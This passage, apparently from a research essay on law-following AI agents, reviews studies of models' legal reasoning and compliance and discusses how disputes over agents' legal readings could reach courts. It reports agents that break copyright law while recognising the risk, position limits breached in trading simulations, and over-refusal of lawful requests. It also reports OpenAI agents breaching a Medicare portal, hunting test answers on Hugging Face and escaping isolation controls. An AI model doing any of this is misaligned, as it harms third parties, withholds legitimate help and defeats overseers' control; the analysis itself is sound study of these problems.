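This is good evidence that recent models can extract more from a contract than most lawyers do in a quick survey. But the right answer was whatever the parties had written, and a court ruling on a disputed statute has no hidden clause to uncover. The models also relied heavily on what such contracts usually contain. When Arbel and Hoffman gave them only the contract's title, they were still right 68% of the time. Where the parties had agreed to something unusual, the models were right about 60% of the time, which was still better than any group of people.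 An agent might similarly misread a statute that departs from the usual pattern.

Researchers were predicting court judgments well before language models became popular. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported 79% accuracy on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, but their system worked from the court's summary of the facts, which judges write when they already know the outcome. In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman correctly classified about 70% of US Supreme Court decisions across two centuries. In recent years the Court has reversed the lower court in about 70% of its cases, so someone who always guessed "reverse" would now do about as well.

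A law-following agent has a harder task than predicting who would win a court case, because it has only its principal's account of the facts and must estimate a probability to compare with its risk threshold. The available data also come from contested disputes. Parties usually settle or drop the clear ones, so a model could be well calibrated on court cases but badly calibrated on an agent's routine decisions.

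### Whether models decide as judges do

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The versions of the case differed in whether they presented the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did. GPT-4o was influenced more by precedent, as law students had been in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

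Posner and Saran repeated the exercise in *Silicon Formalism*, this time with GPT-5 and 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a passenger was hurt in a road accident while riding with a friend. The participants had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether a firm rule or a looser standard governed the choice. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. In an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

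A newer model was therefore more accurate but no more like a judge. Posner and Saran don't think its accuracy makes it a better judge. GPT decided like the students, and most people would prefer a professional judge to a student. Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's view that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

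That argument assumes that judges depart from rules for good reasons, but sympathy can also favour a litigant who is better dressed or more like the judge. Some formalism is desirable in a law-following agent, which should refuse to help with a fraud even if the fraudster has a sad story. Formalism is less desirable when it leads the agent to stop a claimant's benefits because her form arrived a day late from hospital.

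Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found the same rigidity on a larger scale. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against fairness. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice.

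When Katz and Zamir asked the models to predict what judges would decide, the models became somewhat less formalist but stayed far more rigid than people. This is the most relevant result for a forecasting agent. For example, judges might excuse a late rent payment in 30% of hardship cases while a model puts the chance at 5%. An agent that declines to evict when the chance is above 20% would then go ahead when it should have declined.

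Posner's lecture offers an explanation, which he calls the "paradox of the official story". Models learn from judicial opinions, which give the formal reasons for a decision but leave out much of what influenced the judge. If he is right, adding more opinions to the training data won't fix the problem, but adding records of who won, with the facts as each side presented them, might help.

Models' legal judgments can be closer to those of ordinary people than to those of judges. Many laws depend on what a reasonable person would do, and *The Generative Reasonable Person* repeats three published experiments on negligence, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 simulated responses. In the negligence experiment, the models gave how common a precaution was the same heavy weight that human jurors did. O'Keefe and colleagues add that in other replications models differed from people, sometimes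 depending on which model the researchers used.

### How far answers shift with the wording and the model

In 2024 a federal appeals judge asked AI models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answers helpful, although the court decided the case on other grounds. Several scholars replied that such answers are too unstable for a court to use.

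Jonathan Choi tested models' legal judgments in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, first circulated in 2025, and found them "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model". In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues asked models whether a legal text covered a given set of facts, and found that changing the format of the question could reverse the answer. The models' answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2026), by Brandon Waldon and colleagues, draws on how companies design and develop chatbots to argue that lawyers risk relying on them inappropriately to settle what a text means.

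Unstable answers are especially dangerous when an agent's principal wants approval. Suppose an agent judges an act unlawful under 90% of the ways someone might describe it. A principal who tries 20 descriptions, each with an independent 10% chance of approval, has an 88% chance of getting at least one approval. The principal doesn't need to understand the law to do this, and might not even realise they are shopping for an answer.

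Newer models seem less sensitive to how a question is worded when it has a definite answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested models on general benchmarks, not legal ones, using GPT-4o to rewrite prompts in twelve ways. It found that earlier work had overstated models' sensitivity to wording, partly because rigid scoring methods marked good answers wrong when they came in an unexpected format. In Arbel and Hoffman's contract experiment, differently trained models given varied prompts usually returned the same answer.

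Both findings concern questions with known answers, unlike the vague rules on which the five open models disagreed in He and colleagues' experiment. Contract law also has questions without an agreed answer. Some scholars regard a contract as a promise that it is wrong to break, while others, following Holmes, regard it as an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that models differ on such questions, so that choosing a model "is now an exercise of legal judgment". Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software, and so has a commercial interest in how lawyers choose models, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. An office that switches from one company's agent to another's may change its reading of the law without anyone deciding to.

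### Whether agents obey the law during a task

A model that knows the law may still break it. Kolt and colleagues point out that most legal tests measure what models can do with law, not whether agents comply with it, and that the existing compliance tests cover narrow areas.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on European Union law. The researchers wrote 60 innocent requests and used a model to expand them to 600, covering data protection, copyright, consumer protection, competition, discrimination and scientific misconduct. An agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully, and the researchers checked the commands it sent to its software tools to see which it did. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55% of runs, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

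These figures are rough. The margins of error were about nine points either way, so even the best and worst models' ranges overlap slightly. In one category the agents used the necessary tool in only about 30% of runs, and the researchers had to discard the rest. All seven models are also now well behind the best. The most useful result may be from a side experiment. Lichkovski and colleagues put the text of the relevant laws into Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions and told it to comply, but its performance barely changed. If it had broken the law mainly because it lacked the text, supplying the text should have helped a lot.

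In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) looked more closely at why agents fail. They asked eleven agents to choose a photograph for a company's web page, merchandise or investor presentation. Half of the 200 photographs came from the US National Park Service and were free to use. The other half were similar-looking copyrighted stock images without watermarks. To tell them apart, an agent had to open a file's metadata, which contained a copyright notice. The researchers also varied the request and gave the same tasks to 176 people without legal training.

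| Share of choices that infringed copyright, averaged over the three tasks | Plain request | Told to respect copyright | In a hurry | Told not to worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

With a plain request, Llama 4 Scout did no better than picking photographs at random, which would infringe half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did slightly better, about as well as people. The figures for people are less certain because only about 15 people faced each combination of task and request.

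Every proprietary model infringed copyright less often when the user dismissed licences than when the user didn't mention them. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may prompt an agent to comply. People and open-weight models infringed more often when the user dismissed licences. When asked to respect copyright, people almost always did, and they complied more often than any model.

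### Ignorance, misreading and disobedience

An agent can break the law because it does not know the relevant law, because it misreads the law, or because it reaches the right legal conclusion and acts against it. A total score combines these failures, but they need different remedies. Better training data or a legal database might fix a lack of knowledge, while misreading calls for better reasoning or someone who can correct the mistake. These remedies would do little to stop an agent from disregarding its own conclusion.

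Hui and colleagues examined 100 infringing choices by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen-3VL. In about 45 of them, the agent never opened the metadata. This is a fourth kind of failure, since an agent may know copyright law well and still not check the fact that determines whether its choice is legal. Ignorance of the law seems to explain little, because a one-line reminder that didn't explain copyright law cut every model's infringements by at least half.

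In about 25 cases, the agent read the notice and used the photograph anyway. Sometimes it had checked so many files that it lost track of which ones were restricted. Sometimes it reasoned that the user must have cleared the rights because the photograph was in the project folder, but having a copy of a photograph doesn't give anyone a licence to publish it. In about ten cases, the agent noted the legal risk but put the user's wishes first, as an AI henchman would. The remaining errors varied and included invented file names. These categories are based on the agents' written reasoning, which may not show what produced the choice, so the proportions are only a guide.

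Financial rules provide a clearer example of an agent that can comply but doesn't. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (November 2026) tested eight models in simulated markets, with three settings for the intent behind the task. In one setting, GPT-5.4 exceeded a limit on the size of its position in 2% of the trials in which it acted, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in 92%. In another setting, none of the eight models exceeded the limit. GPT-5.4-mini could evidently keep to the limit, but whether it did depended on the setting.

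Agents can also follow rules too strictly. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help users get around rules even when those rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A developer who trained agents only to reduce violations could make this worse. For example, an agent that refused every request involving a photograph would never infringe a photograph's copyright, but it would be useless to a web designer.

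### What models answer when asked why they obey

In the 1980s the American psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed people in Chicago about their contact with the police and courts and how often they broke everyday laws. He argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people comply largely because they regard the authorities as legitimate, and that fear of punishment matters less than many policymakers assume. In *Why AIs (Might) Obey the Law* (2026), Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt put versions of his questions to nine AI models. They asked about compliance and four possible reasons for it: deterrence, morality, peer disapproval and a sense of obligation to obey the law.

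Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026) reprints Sachdeva and Kolt's summary of their results. When the models answered as if they were human respondents, their attitudes were mostly alike and close to those of Tyler's average respondent, but they differed sharply on the obligation to obey. When the researchers assigned them a race, gender or other background, the answers changed substantially and sometimes followed stereotypes. The researchers then asked about tasks that AI models perform in practice. All nine models reported almost complete compliance, though some expressed a strong obligation to obey the law and others were more neutral.

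The compliance that models report is hard to reconcile with *Copyright-Bench*, where even the best agents infringed in more than a third of plain requests. People also describe themselves as more law-abiding than they are, and a model's survey answers are weak evidence of its conduct because they are text that its training made likely. Differences in how strongly models express an obligation to obey the law may be more informative. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that treat the law as a reason for acting, as Hart's internal point of view requires, and the survey suggests that developers have trained models to express that attitude to very different degrees. Researchers would still need to test whether models that express a stronger obligation break fewer laws.

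### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task at the time. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), it had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the portal's public reporting interface, without a private account or password. It reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

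OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after a separate incident. It told the government on September 10, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The company later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In September, Australia began investigating whether the breach had broken the law.

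Nobody had asked the agent to break into anything, so the case resembles the copyright tests more than the scenario of a tyrant with AI henchmen. Any of the failures described above could have produced the same conduct. The agent might never have considered computer crime law while it looked for health statistics. It might have assumed that a public interface gave it permission to use whatever lay behind it, a mistake related to the argument about gates and public web pages in the scraping cases. Or it might have recognised that the access was unauthorised and continued anyway. Investigators would need a record of the agent's reasoning to distinguish these explanations, and that record might be incomplete.

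For almost two months, neither the government nor the developer had identified the breach, and for about another month only the developer had. This delay matters for every design that relies on outside correction, because a court can't correct conduct that nobody has noticed.

### One mistake in every copy

Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. If those weights lead the model to misread a clause, its copies will tend to misread it in every case where the clause matters. Random sampling and the details of each case add some variation, but the copies lack the differences in education and experience that lead human officials to make different mistakes.

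Suppose 100 offices each decide 100 claims under a new clause. In each office, one official handles all the claims and has an independent 5% chance of misreading the clause. On average, five officials will misread it, which means 500 bad decisions out of 10,000. If every office instead uses the same model, and the model has a 5% chance of misreading the clause, the average is still 500, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

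The 500 scattered mistakes are also easier to find. A claimant whose neighbour won on the same facts has reason to suspect an error, and her lawyer can show the court that offices disagree. When every office makes the same mistake, similar cases get the same result, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Asking several copies to vote doesn't help much either. If five independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them is right about 94% of the time, but five copies that make the same mistakes are still right only about 80% of the time. Katz and Zamir found that models' decisions vary far less than people's. They consider consistency generally a virtue but also discuss its drawbacks.

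Models from different companies can also make the same mistake. In the dispute over the tea company's bottles, Arbel and Hoffman asked a follow-up question about the price that the supplier could charge. In all 84 runs where the models had answered the main question correctly, they got the follow-up wrong, and in 81 they gave the same wrong answer, that the supplier could charge only the contract price. Arbel and Hoffman suspect that the models gave too much weight to the price list at the start of the contract. People did much better on this question. An office that used six companies' models to check one another would have found them almost unanimous in the wrong answer.

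Human institutions can repeat a single error too, when everyone follows the same memo or uses the same software. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which didn't involve AI, calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across fortnights, as if they earned the same amount in each. The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from roughly 433,000 people. In late 2019, after one of them took it to court, it conceded that the method had no proper legal basis.

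That episode also shows that a shared error has an advantage, because one correction can reach every case. A developer that accepts a court's ruling would still have to check that the change to its model worked and didn't introduce a different mistake. The Institute for Law & AI has raised the related question of when the law should treat several instances of one model as identical actors.

### What the results mean for each design

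An agent that relies on its own legal judgment can now be expected to read settled law well, often better than the officials it would work beside. There is much less evidence that it reads disputed law well, which is where relying on its own judgment gives it the most power. The conduct tests also show that an agent may never estimate legal risk, in which case a legal risk threshold has no effect. In the copyright test, the most common failure was not checking. A developer could require a legal check before any consequential action. The effect of a one-line reminder suggests that this would prevent many violations, though it would slow the agent somewhat.

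Accuracy on exams and contracts is only indirect evidence that an agent can predict rulings. Such an agent needs calibrated probabilities for disputes that have not reached a court, and models that forecast judges' decisions are still more formalist than the judges. Whether this is a defect depends on what the designer wants to predict. GPT-5's record in *Silicon Formalism* is encouraging if the target is a court that applies the rules without sympathy. But the model will underestimate how often real judges, acting honestly, make exceptions for hardship.

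An agent that defers to officials needs less legal skill, and misreadings of the law then come from an identifiable office instead of the model. But the agent must still notice that a legal question has arisen, give the office the right facts and follow the answer even when its user wants something else. In *Copyright-Bench*, agents told plainly to respect copyright still infringed in roughly 10% to 25% of tasks, depending on the model. If agents followed officials' opinions only as reliably as they followed that instruction, deference would fail about as often. Newer models may do better, but a government should test whether they do before relying on them.

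One argument for copying courts' methods was that an agent could give its reasons to a reviewer. Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons had little effect on models' decisions, though it affected people's. Posner also doubts that the reasons models give produced their answers, so a sound argument is weak evidence of how the agent would decide the next case.

People who want legal authority to stay outside AI systems can't rely on the claim that judges are more accurate, at least on questions with a settled answer. A better argument is that only someone with a different view of the law is likely to notice shared errors. For close cases, Posner wants a person to decide, even if their choice is no better than a coin toss, "so we can argue about it".

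## How a dispute over an agent's reading of the law would be resolved

A person who disagrees with a landlord's or an official's reading of the law can usually find someone to sue. This is harder with an AI agent. The agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and the company whose training produced its reading often has no part in the dispute. American federal courts also require a plaintiff to have standing, meaning a real injury that the defendant caused and a court order could remedy. For these reasons, many of an agent's readings will never come before a judge.

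### A user says the agent was wrong to refuse

Suppose a tenants' group asks a commercial AI agent to collect eviction cases from a county court's public website and write to each tenant offering free legal help. The agent refuses because it reads a state privacy statute as forbidding mailings based on court records. The group's lawyer is sure the statute covers only advertising.

The group could sue the developer, but developers generally have no duty to carry out every lawful request from a customer. Their terms of service commonly permit refusals and cap damages at a small sum, so a judge could dismiss the claim without considering the privacy statute. The group could instead ask a court to interpret the statute, but it would need an opponent, and no official has threatened to enforce the statute against the group. So no court reviews the agent's reading. The group can write the letters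 by hand or try another company's agent, which may have learned the same reading.

Someone harmed by an agent's illegal act can usually sue, but people who are wrongly refused often have small losses and no legal claim. If an agent misreads the law and its refusals waste $40 worth of time for each of 50,000 customers, they lose $2 million together, but a class action would fail because none of them has a legal right to the service. The developer may owe large damages if its agent does something illegal, so it has a financial reason to make the agent refuse even when the legal risk is low. Courts are unlikely to rule that the agent refuses too much.

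A large customer could negotiate a contract in which the developer promises that the agent will carry out lawful instructions. A court would then have to decide whether a refused instruction was lawful. Few developers would want to make that promise, since an agent with a low threshold for refusing will refuse many lawful instructions by design. Discrimination law also gives some users a claim. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate by sex, so a man might sue if an agent refused him something it would have done for a woman. But the court could decide that case without ruling on whether his request was legal.

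People have stronger rights when the government refuses them something. If an agent at the Social Security Administration rejects a disability claim, the claimant can ask for reconsideration, then a hearing, then review by the agency's Appeals Council, and can finally sue in federal court. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave for it, so a judge can send the claim back if those grounds rest on a misreading of the law.

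This works only if the agency discloses its real grounds. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI-written explanations need safeguards against manipulation by the agency, so that they give the actual reasons for a decision and not a later justification meant to discourage appeals. It adds that explanations written by officials have the same problem. The paper also suggests that the software that explains a decision could tell claimants without lawyers how to appeal, but should not advise them on whether to do so.

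### A third party says the agent broke the law

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they had accessed five customer datasets.

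Under the CFAA, the anti-hacking statute at issue in the hiQ dispute, a victim with at least $5,000 in losses can sue for damages and an injunction. Hugging Face would have to show that someone intentionally accessed its computers without authorization. OpenAI could answer that nobody at the company intended the access. Courts have not settled whether an agent's apparent goal can count as its developer's intention.

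California avoided that question by suing over the company's own conduct. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models bypassed controls meant to isolate them, and said it was tightening those controls and adding monitoring.

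The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants restitution, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting every customer who relied on a misleading statement would make the total far larger. The orders could matter more than the money because they would apply directly to the developer and could require it to change how it tests its models. But the court could grant everything the state wants without ruling on how an agent should read computer crime law.

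Most victims will find it easier to sue the business that used the agent, as the bereaved passenger did with Air Canada. An injunction in such a case binds the business, its staff and anyone who knowingly helps it disobey. The business can switch the agent off or give it new instructions, but it can't retrain the model, and the developer can usually go on selling that model to others. An award of damages doesn't require the business or the developer to change anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 ruling that let a job applicant proceed with a claim that Workday, which supplied AI screening software, had acted as the employers' agent. If such claims succeed, plaintiffs will have a way to bring the supplier into court.

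Regulators have sometimes forced changes to a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face recognition algorithms that it had developed with users' photos. The requirement was part of a settlement over how the company had obtained its data. A regulator that objected to a model's reading of a statute would probably have a harder case, especially if the statute was unclear.

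### An official says the agent misread the law

An official who disagrees with an agent rarely needs to go to court. In the earlier example of the wind farm permits, the Interior Department could buy a different agent or have an employee sign the permits. If it wanted compensation, it could bring a claim under its contract with the agent's developer. A contracting officer would decide the claim first, and the developer could appeal to a board or to the Court of Federal Claims. The officer, board or court would have to interpret the land statute only if the developer had promised in the contract that the agent would read it correctly.

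The department couldn't ask a federal court who was right. Federal courts have refused to give advisory opinions since 1793, when the Supreme Court justices declined to answer the Washington administration's legal questions about American neutrality in the war between Britain and France. A wind company still waiting for its permit could sue over the delay, but the court would normally order the department to make a decision without telling it what to decide. The order would go to the department, and the model's developer could leave the model unchanged.

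Even if the agent was right about the law, its objection may disappear once the official overrides it. The agent can't sue to defend its reading. *Superintelligence and Law* mentions that agents might get around this by hiring people to act for them through websites that already offer the service. But few governments would accept an agent that hired a stranger to sue the department it works for.

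Congress could instead require departments to send an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency, a record of every time someone overrides an agent's refusal on legal grounds. That would work best for single abuses by junior officials. It would be a weaker check on a president, since President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. It would also add nothing if the agent deferred to legal memos from the president's own lawyers, because the agent would have no objection to record.

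### Two companies' agents disagree

Suppose a state law gives business buyers 30 days to pay after they receive goods, after which interest accrues at 12% a year. The supplier's agent counts from the day the truck arrived, while the buyer's agent counts from the day staff finished inspecting the goods, 15 days later. On a $200,000 invoice, the difference is about $986 in interest.

Either company could sue the other, and a judge could decide when receipt occurs and award the interest. Neither would pay a lawyer to argue over $986. But if the agents had the same disagreement over 5,000 invoices, about $4.9 million would be at stake and a lawsuit would be worthwhile. The agents' consistency would therefore help bring the question to court. Neither developer would be a party, though, so the judgment wouldn't require either of them to change its model.

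Many companies agree to use private arbitration instead of going to court. An arbitrator's ruling binds only the parties and is often confidential, so other users of the two models might never hear of it. American courts rarely overturn such a ruling, even when the arbitrator got the law wrong.

Some writers propose tribunals designed for agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a judicial body in which "appellate agents" would settle disputes using logs signed by secure hardware, and build up "Machine Case Law" that all participants could inspect. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a more modest proposal, which an AI agent posted on a social network for agents in February 2026. A buyer's payment would go into escrow, and arbitrators who had put up their own money as security could divide it between the parties.

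These systems could handle simple questions about payment and delivery. Their authority would come only from the parties' agreement, so they could not settle what a statute means for anyone else. Laws also differ on whether a machine can arbitrate. French domestic arbitration requires a human arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone, but a human arbitrator reviews its draft awards. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says arbitrators may eventually be AI agents, but expects people will still need independent tribunals, partly for the emotional satisfaction of a resolution.

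### Getting a ruling into the model

Even a clear ruling has no effect on a deployed agent until someone updates the agent. A developer or customer can add the ruling to a database that the agent searches before acting, or write a new instruction that applies to every task. The developer can also retrain the model.

Adding the ruling to a database is the fastest of these and could be done within hours, but the agent still has to find the ruling, see that it applies and read it correctly. A new instruction is harder to miss, but someone must condense the judgment into a few lines, and the agent then follows those lines instead of the court's own words. If a judge holds that a prison may not withhold prescribed medicine "without a medical reason", and the developer writes "never withhold prescribed medicine", the agent may dispense a drug that has become dangerous. Retraining can take weeks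 or months and may alter the model's behaviour on unrelated questions.

Blycha and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for keeping agents up to date with the law. They would register every agent to a responsible person or company and attach machine-readable legal documents listing the laws and rulings it must follow. Software running alongside the agent would check each act beforehand and allow it, block it, or send it to a person or another part of the system. If a higher court reversed a decision, the system would record the change as it would an amendment to a statute. The software would also record which version of the law it applied in each check, so that a court could later see what legal information the agent had.

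The sources such a system would need are patchy. Australia and the United States offer free interfaces that let software retrieve some legislation or regulations as they stood on a given date. Singapore displays old versions of its statutes online but has no such interface. Blycha and colleagues report that most official registers give no machine-readable notice when a law changes. Changes in case law are even harder to track, because courts often limit an earlier decision without saying that they have overruled it. Under the plan, a model would compare an act with the text of a judgment or refer the question to a person, so the agent could still depend on a model's reading.

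The US Social Security Administration has already had to solve a human version of this problem. In the early 1980s, it followed some appeals court rulings only for the people who had won them and applied its own reading of the law to everyone else. It later agreed to follow such rulings throughout the court's region. When a ruling conflicts with its policy, the agency publishes a notice, generally within 120 days, telling staff how to apply the ruling.

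For AI agents, 120 days would be a long time. If an agency's agents make 50,000 decisions a day and 2% of them depend on a reading that a court has just rejected, they will make 1,000 wrong decisions a day. Updating the agents within two days would limit the total to 2,000, while taking 120 days would allow 120,000. But updating quickly is risky because an appeals court may reverse the ruling. The agency would then have to change the agents again, and it might have to reopen everything they had decided in between.

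No court or regulator routinely checks whether such an update worked. The person who won the case can complain if the agent mistreats her again, but she won't see how it treats others. A court could order the agency or developer to run the agent on a set of test cases, some of them written by the winning side's lawyers, and report the results. Judges already appoint independent monitors when they doubt that an institution will obey an order. For example, a court-appointed expert has overseen mental health care in California's prisons since the 1990s.

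The order would also have to be precise. American injunctions must describe in reasonable detail what the defendant has to do or stop doing, and courts often reject orders that merely tell someone to obey the law. A judge could therefore rarely order a developer to "make the agent law-following" without specifying the conduct to be changed. Even a precise order would not reach every copy of the model. Customers may keep using an older version, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it to run on their own computers.

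### What a fair hearing for an agent would involve

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that an agent with legal duties would need some procedural rights at trial, and perhaps substantive rights that support a defence. Although a person's right to a hearing rests partly on her dignity, the case for giving an agent a hearing can rest on accuracy alone, because a court that hears only from people with reasons to blame the agent is likely to get the facts wrong.

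Those people may include the agent's developer and user. If an agent sends private medical records to the wrong company, the user may say the agent misread privacy law, while the developer may say the user gave it false information. They might also find it convenient to agree that the agent acted on its own. A court could appoint a lawyer to argue for the most accurate account of what the agent did, much as courts appoint guardians to protect children's interests in custody cases. Another possible approach is to borrow from lawsuits against property, such as a ship. The ship has no rights, but its owner can join the case to defend it.

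The agent's lawyer would need the instructions, the logs and a working copy of the model. The developer might have retired the model before the trial, so the law would have to require developers to keep copies. The court could then repeat the task many times. If the model made the same legal mistake in 97 runs out of 100, the fault would probably lie in its training or instructions, and the court might order a general correction. If it made the mistake in only three, a second check before each act might be enough. The reruns would be less informative if the model detected that it was being tested.

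An agent might also need defences that people have. Suppose a statute forbids sharing patients' records and a hospital's agent sends one to an ambulance crew to save the patient's life. A nurse who did this could plead necessity. If the agent had no equivalent defence, a court would have to find that it broke the law, and the developer might train it to withhold records even when a patient's life is at risk.

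### Testing agents before use

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent should have to reach a minimum score on a law-following test before officials may use it for high-stakes government work.

Whoever writes the answer key for that test will decide what the agents treat as law. If the developer writes it, the developer is grading its own agents. If an executive agency writes it, the president's lawyers can influence how agents read the limits on the president's power. Federal judges can't supply answers outside an actual case. The test could include only questions that courts have already answered, but it would then leave out the disputed ones, as other legal benchmarks do.

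People would also need a way to challenge the answer key. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may not defer to an agency's reading just because the statute is ambiguous. An official answer key should therefore get no automatic deference in court. If a judge rejected one of its answers, the agency would have to correct the key and retest the agents. Until it did, an agent could lose marks for following the court's reading.

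A single pass mark can also hide serious failures. With a pass mark of 95% on 1,000 questions, an agent could get all 50 questions on unlawful searches wrong and still pass. A better test would set a separate minimum score for each important area of law and measure wrongful refusals as well as illegal acts.

### Voiding what untested agents do

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that Congress could make official acts void if they are substantially traceable to an AI agent that nobody has shown to be law-following. A person facing an order from such an agent could ask a court to set it aside without proving that the order itself was illegal. In private dealings, a person could cancel a bad contract that an AI henchman had tricked them into.

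Voiding an untested agent's acts would give officials a strong reason to test their agents, but it would also undo acts that did no harm. If an untested agent had approved 10,000 pensions, all of them might be void, including those of people who qualified and had already spent the money. Courts deal with a similar problem when the government has appointed an official improperly. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court gave a man a new hearing before a different judge because the first judge's appointment was invalid. Congress could likewise let an affected person choose between keeping the agent's decision and getting a new one from a human.

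Voiding does little about refusals. If an agent never sends a payment, there is no act to cancel, and if it sends a formal rejection, cancelling the letter doesn't pay the claimant. Voiding also can't reverse a death or a leak of private data, and it wouldn't apply to an agent that had passed the test but misread the law in a particular case. The phrase "substantially traceable" would itself cause disputes once agents draft most of what officials sign.

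O'Keefe and colleagues mention technical ways to enforce the same requirement. Government agents could refuse to deal with agents that lack proof of testing, or the government could use chips that run only certified agents. Both would make certification harder to evade, but any mistake in the test would then affect everything that depended on it.

### Asking before acting

An agent's principal can ask a federal court for a declaratory judgment, as hiQ did. Such a judgment states the parties' rights without ordering anyone to act. The Supreme Court held in *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007) that a company could challenge a patent without first breaking its licence agreement. The principal still needs a real dispute with an opponent, which the tenants' group lacked, and the process can take months or years. Declaratory judgments are mostly unavailable for federal tax questions.

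Regulators can answer faster than courts. A company can describe a plan to the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and ask for a no-action letter, which states that the staff won't recommend enforcement if the company goes ahead as described. The letter doesn't bind a court or prevent private lawsuits. The Internal Revenue Service issues private rulings to taxpayers. A taxpayer who described the facts accurately can generally rely on the ruling, but other taxpayers can't cite it as precedent. A developer could ask for a letter covering a type of act that its agents perform often, so that one answer would guide many decisions.

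These letters come from officials, who can't settle what the law means for everyone, and the people affected by the plan might not get to object. Some courts can answer abstract questions. Canada's government can refer a legal question to its Supreme Court, and the governor and legislature of Massachusetts can put questions to that state's highest court. Congress might find it hard to give federal judges the same job, because the limit on advisory opinions comes from the Constitution. It could instead create an expert body to publish opinions on questions that agents often meet, and let anyone harmed by an opinion challenge it in court.

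### One ruling for every agent

If one trial judge could redirect every law-following agent, any unusual views that judge held would have a much larger effect and, as O'Keefe and colleagues warn, people would have more reason to put pressure on judges. They suggest a randomly drawn panel instead. A partial precedent is the three-judge court, which Congress requires for certain election cases because they need an unusual degree of public acceptance. Congress once required these courts for many more constitutional challenges but repealed most of that requirement in 1976, partly because of the burden on judges.

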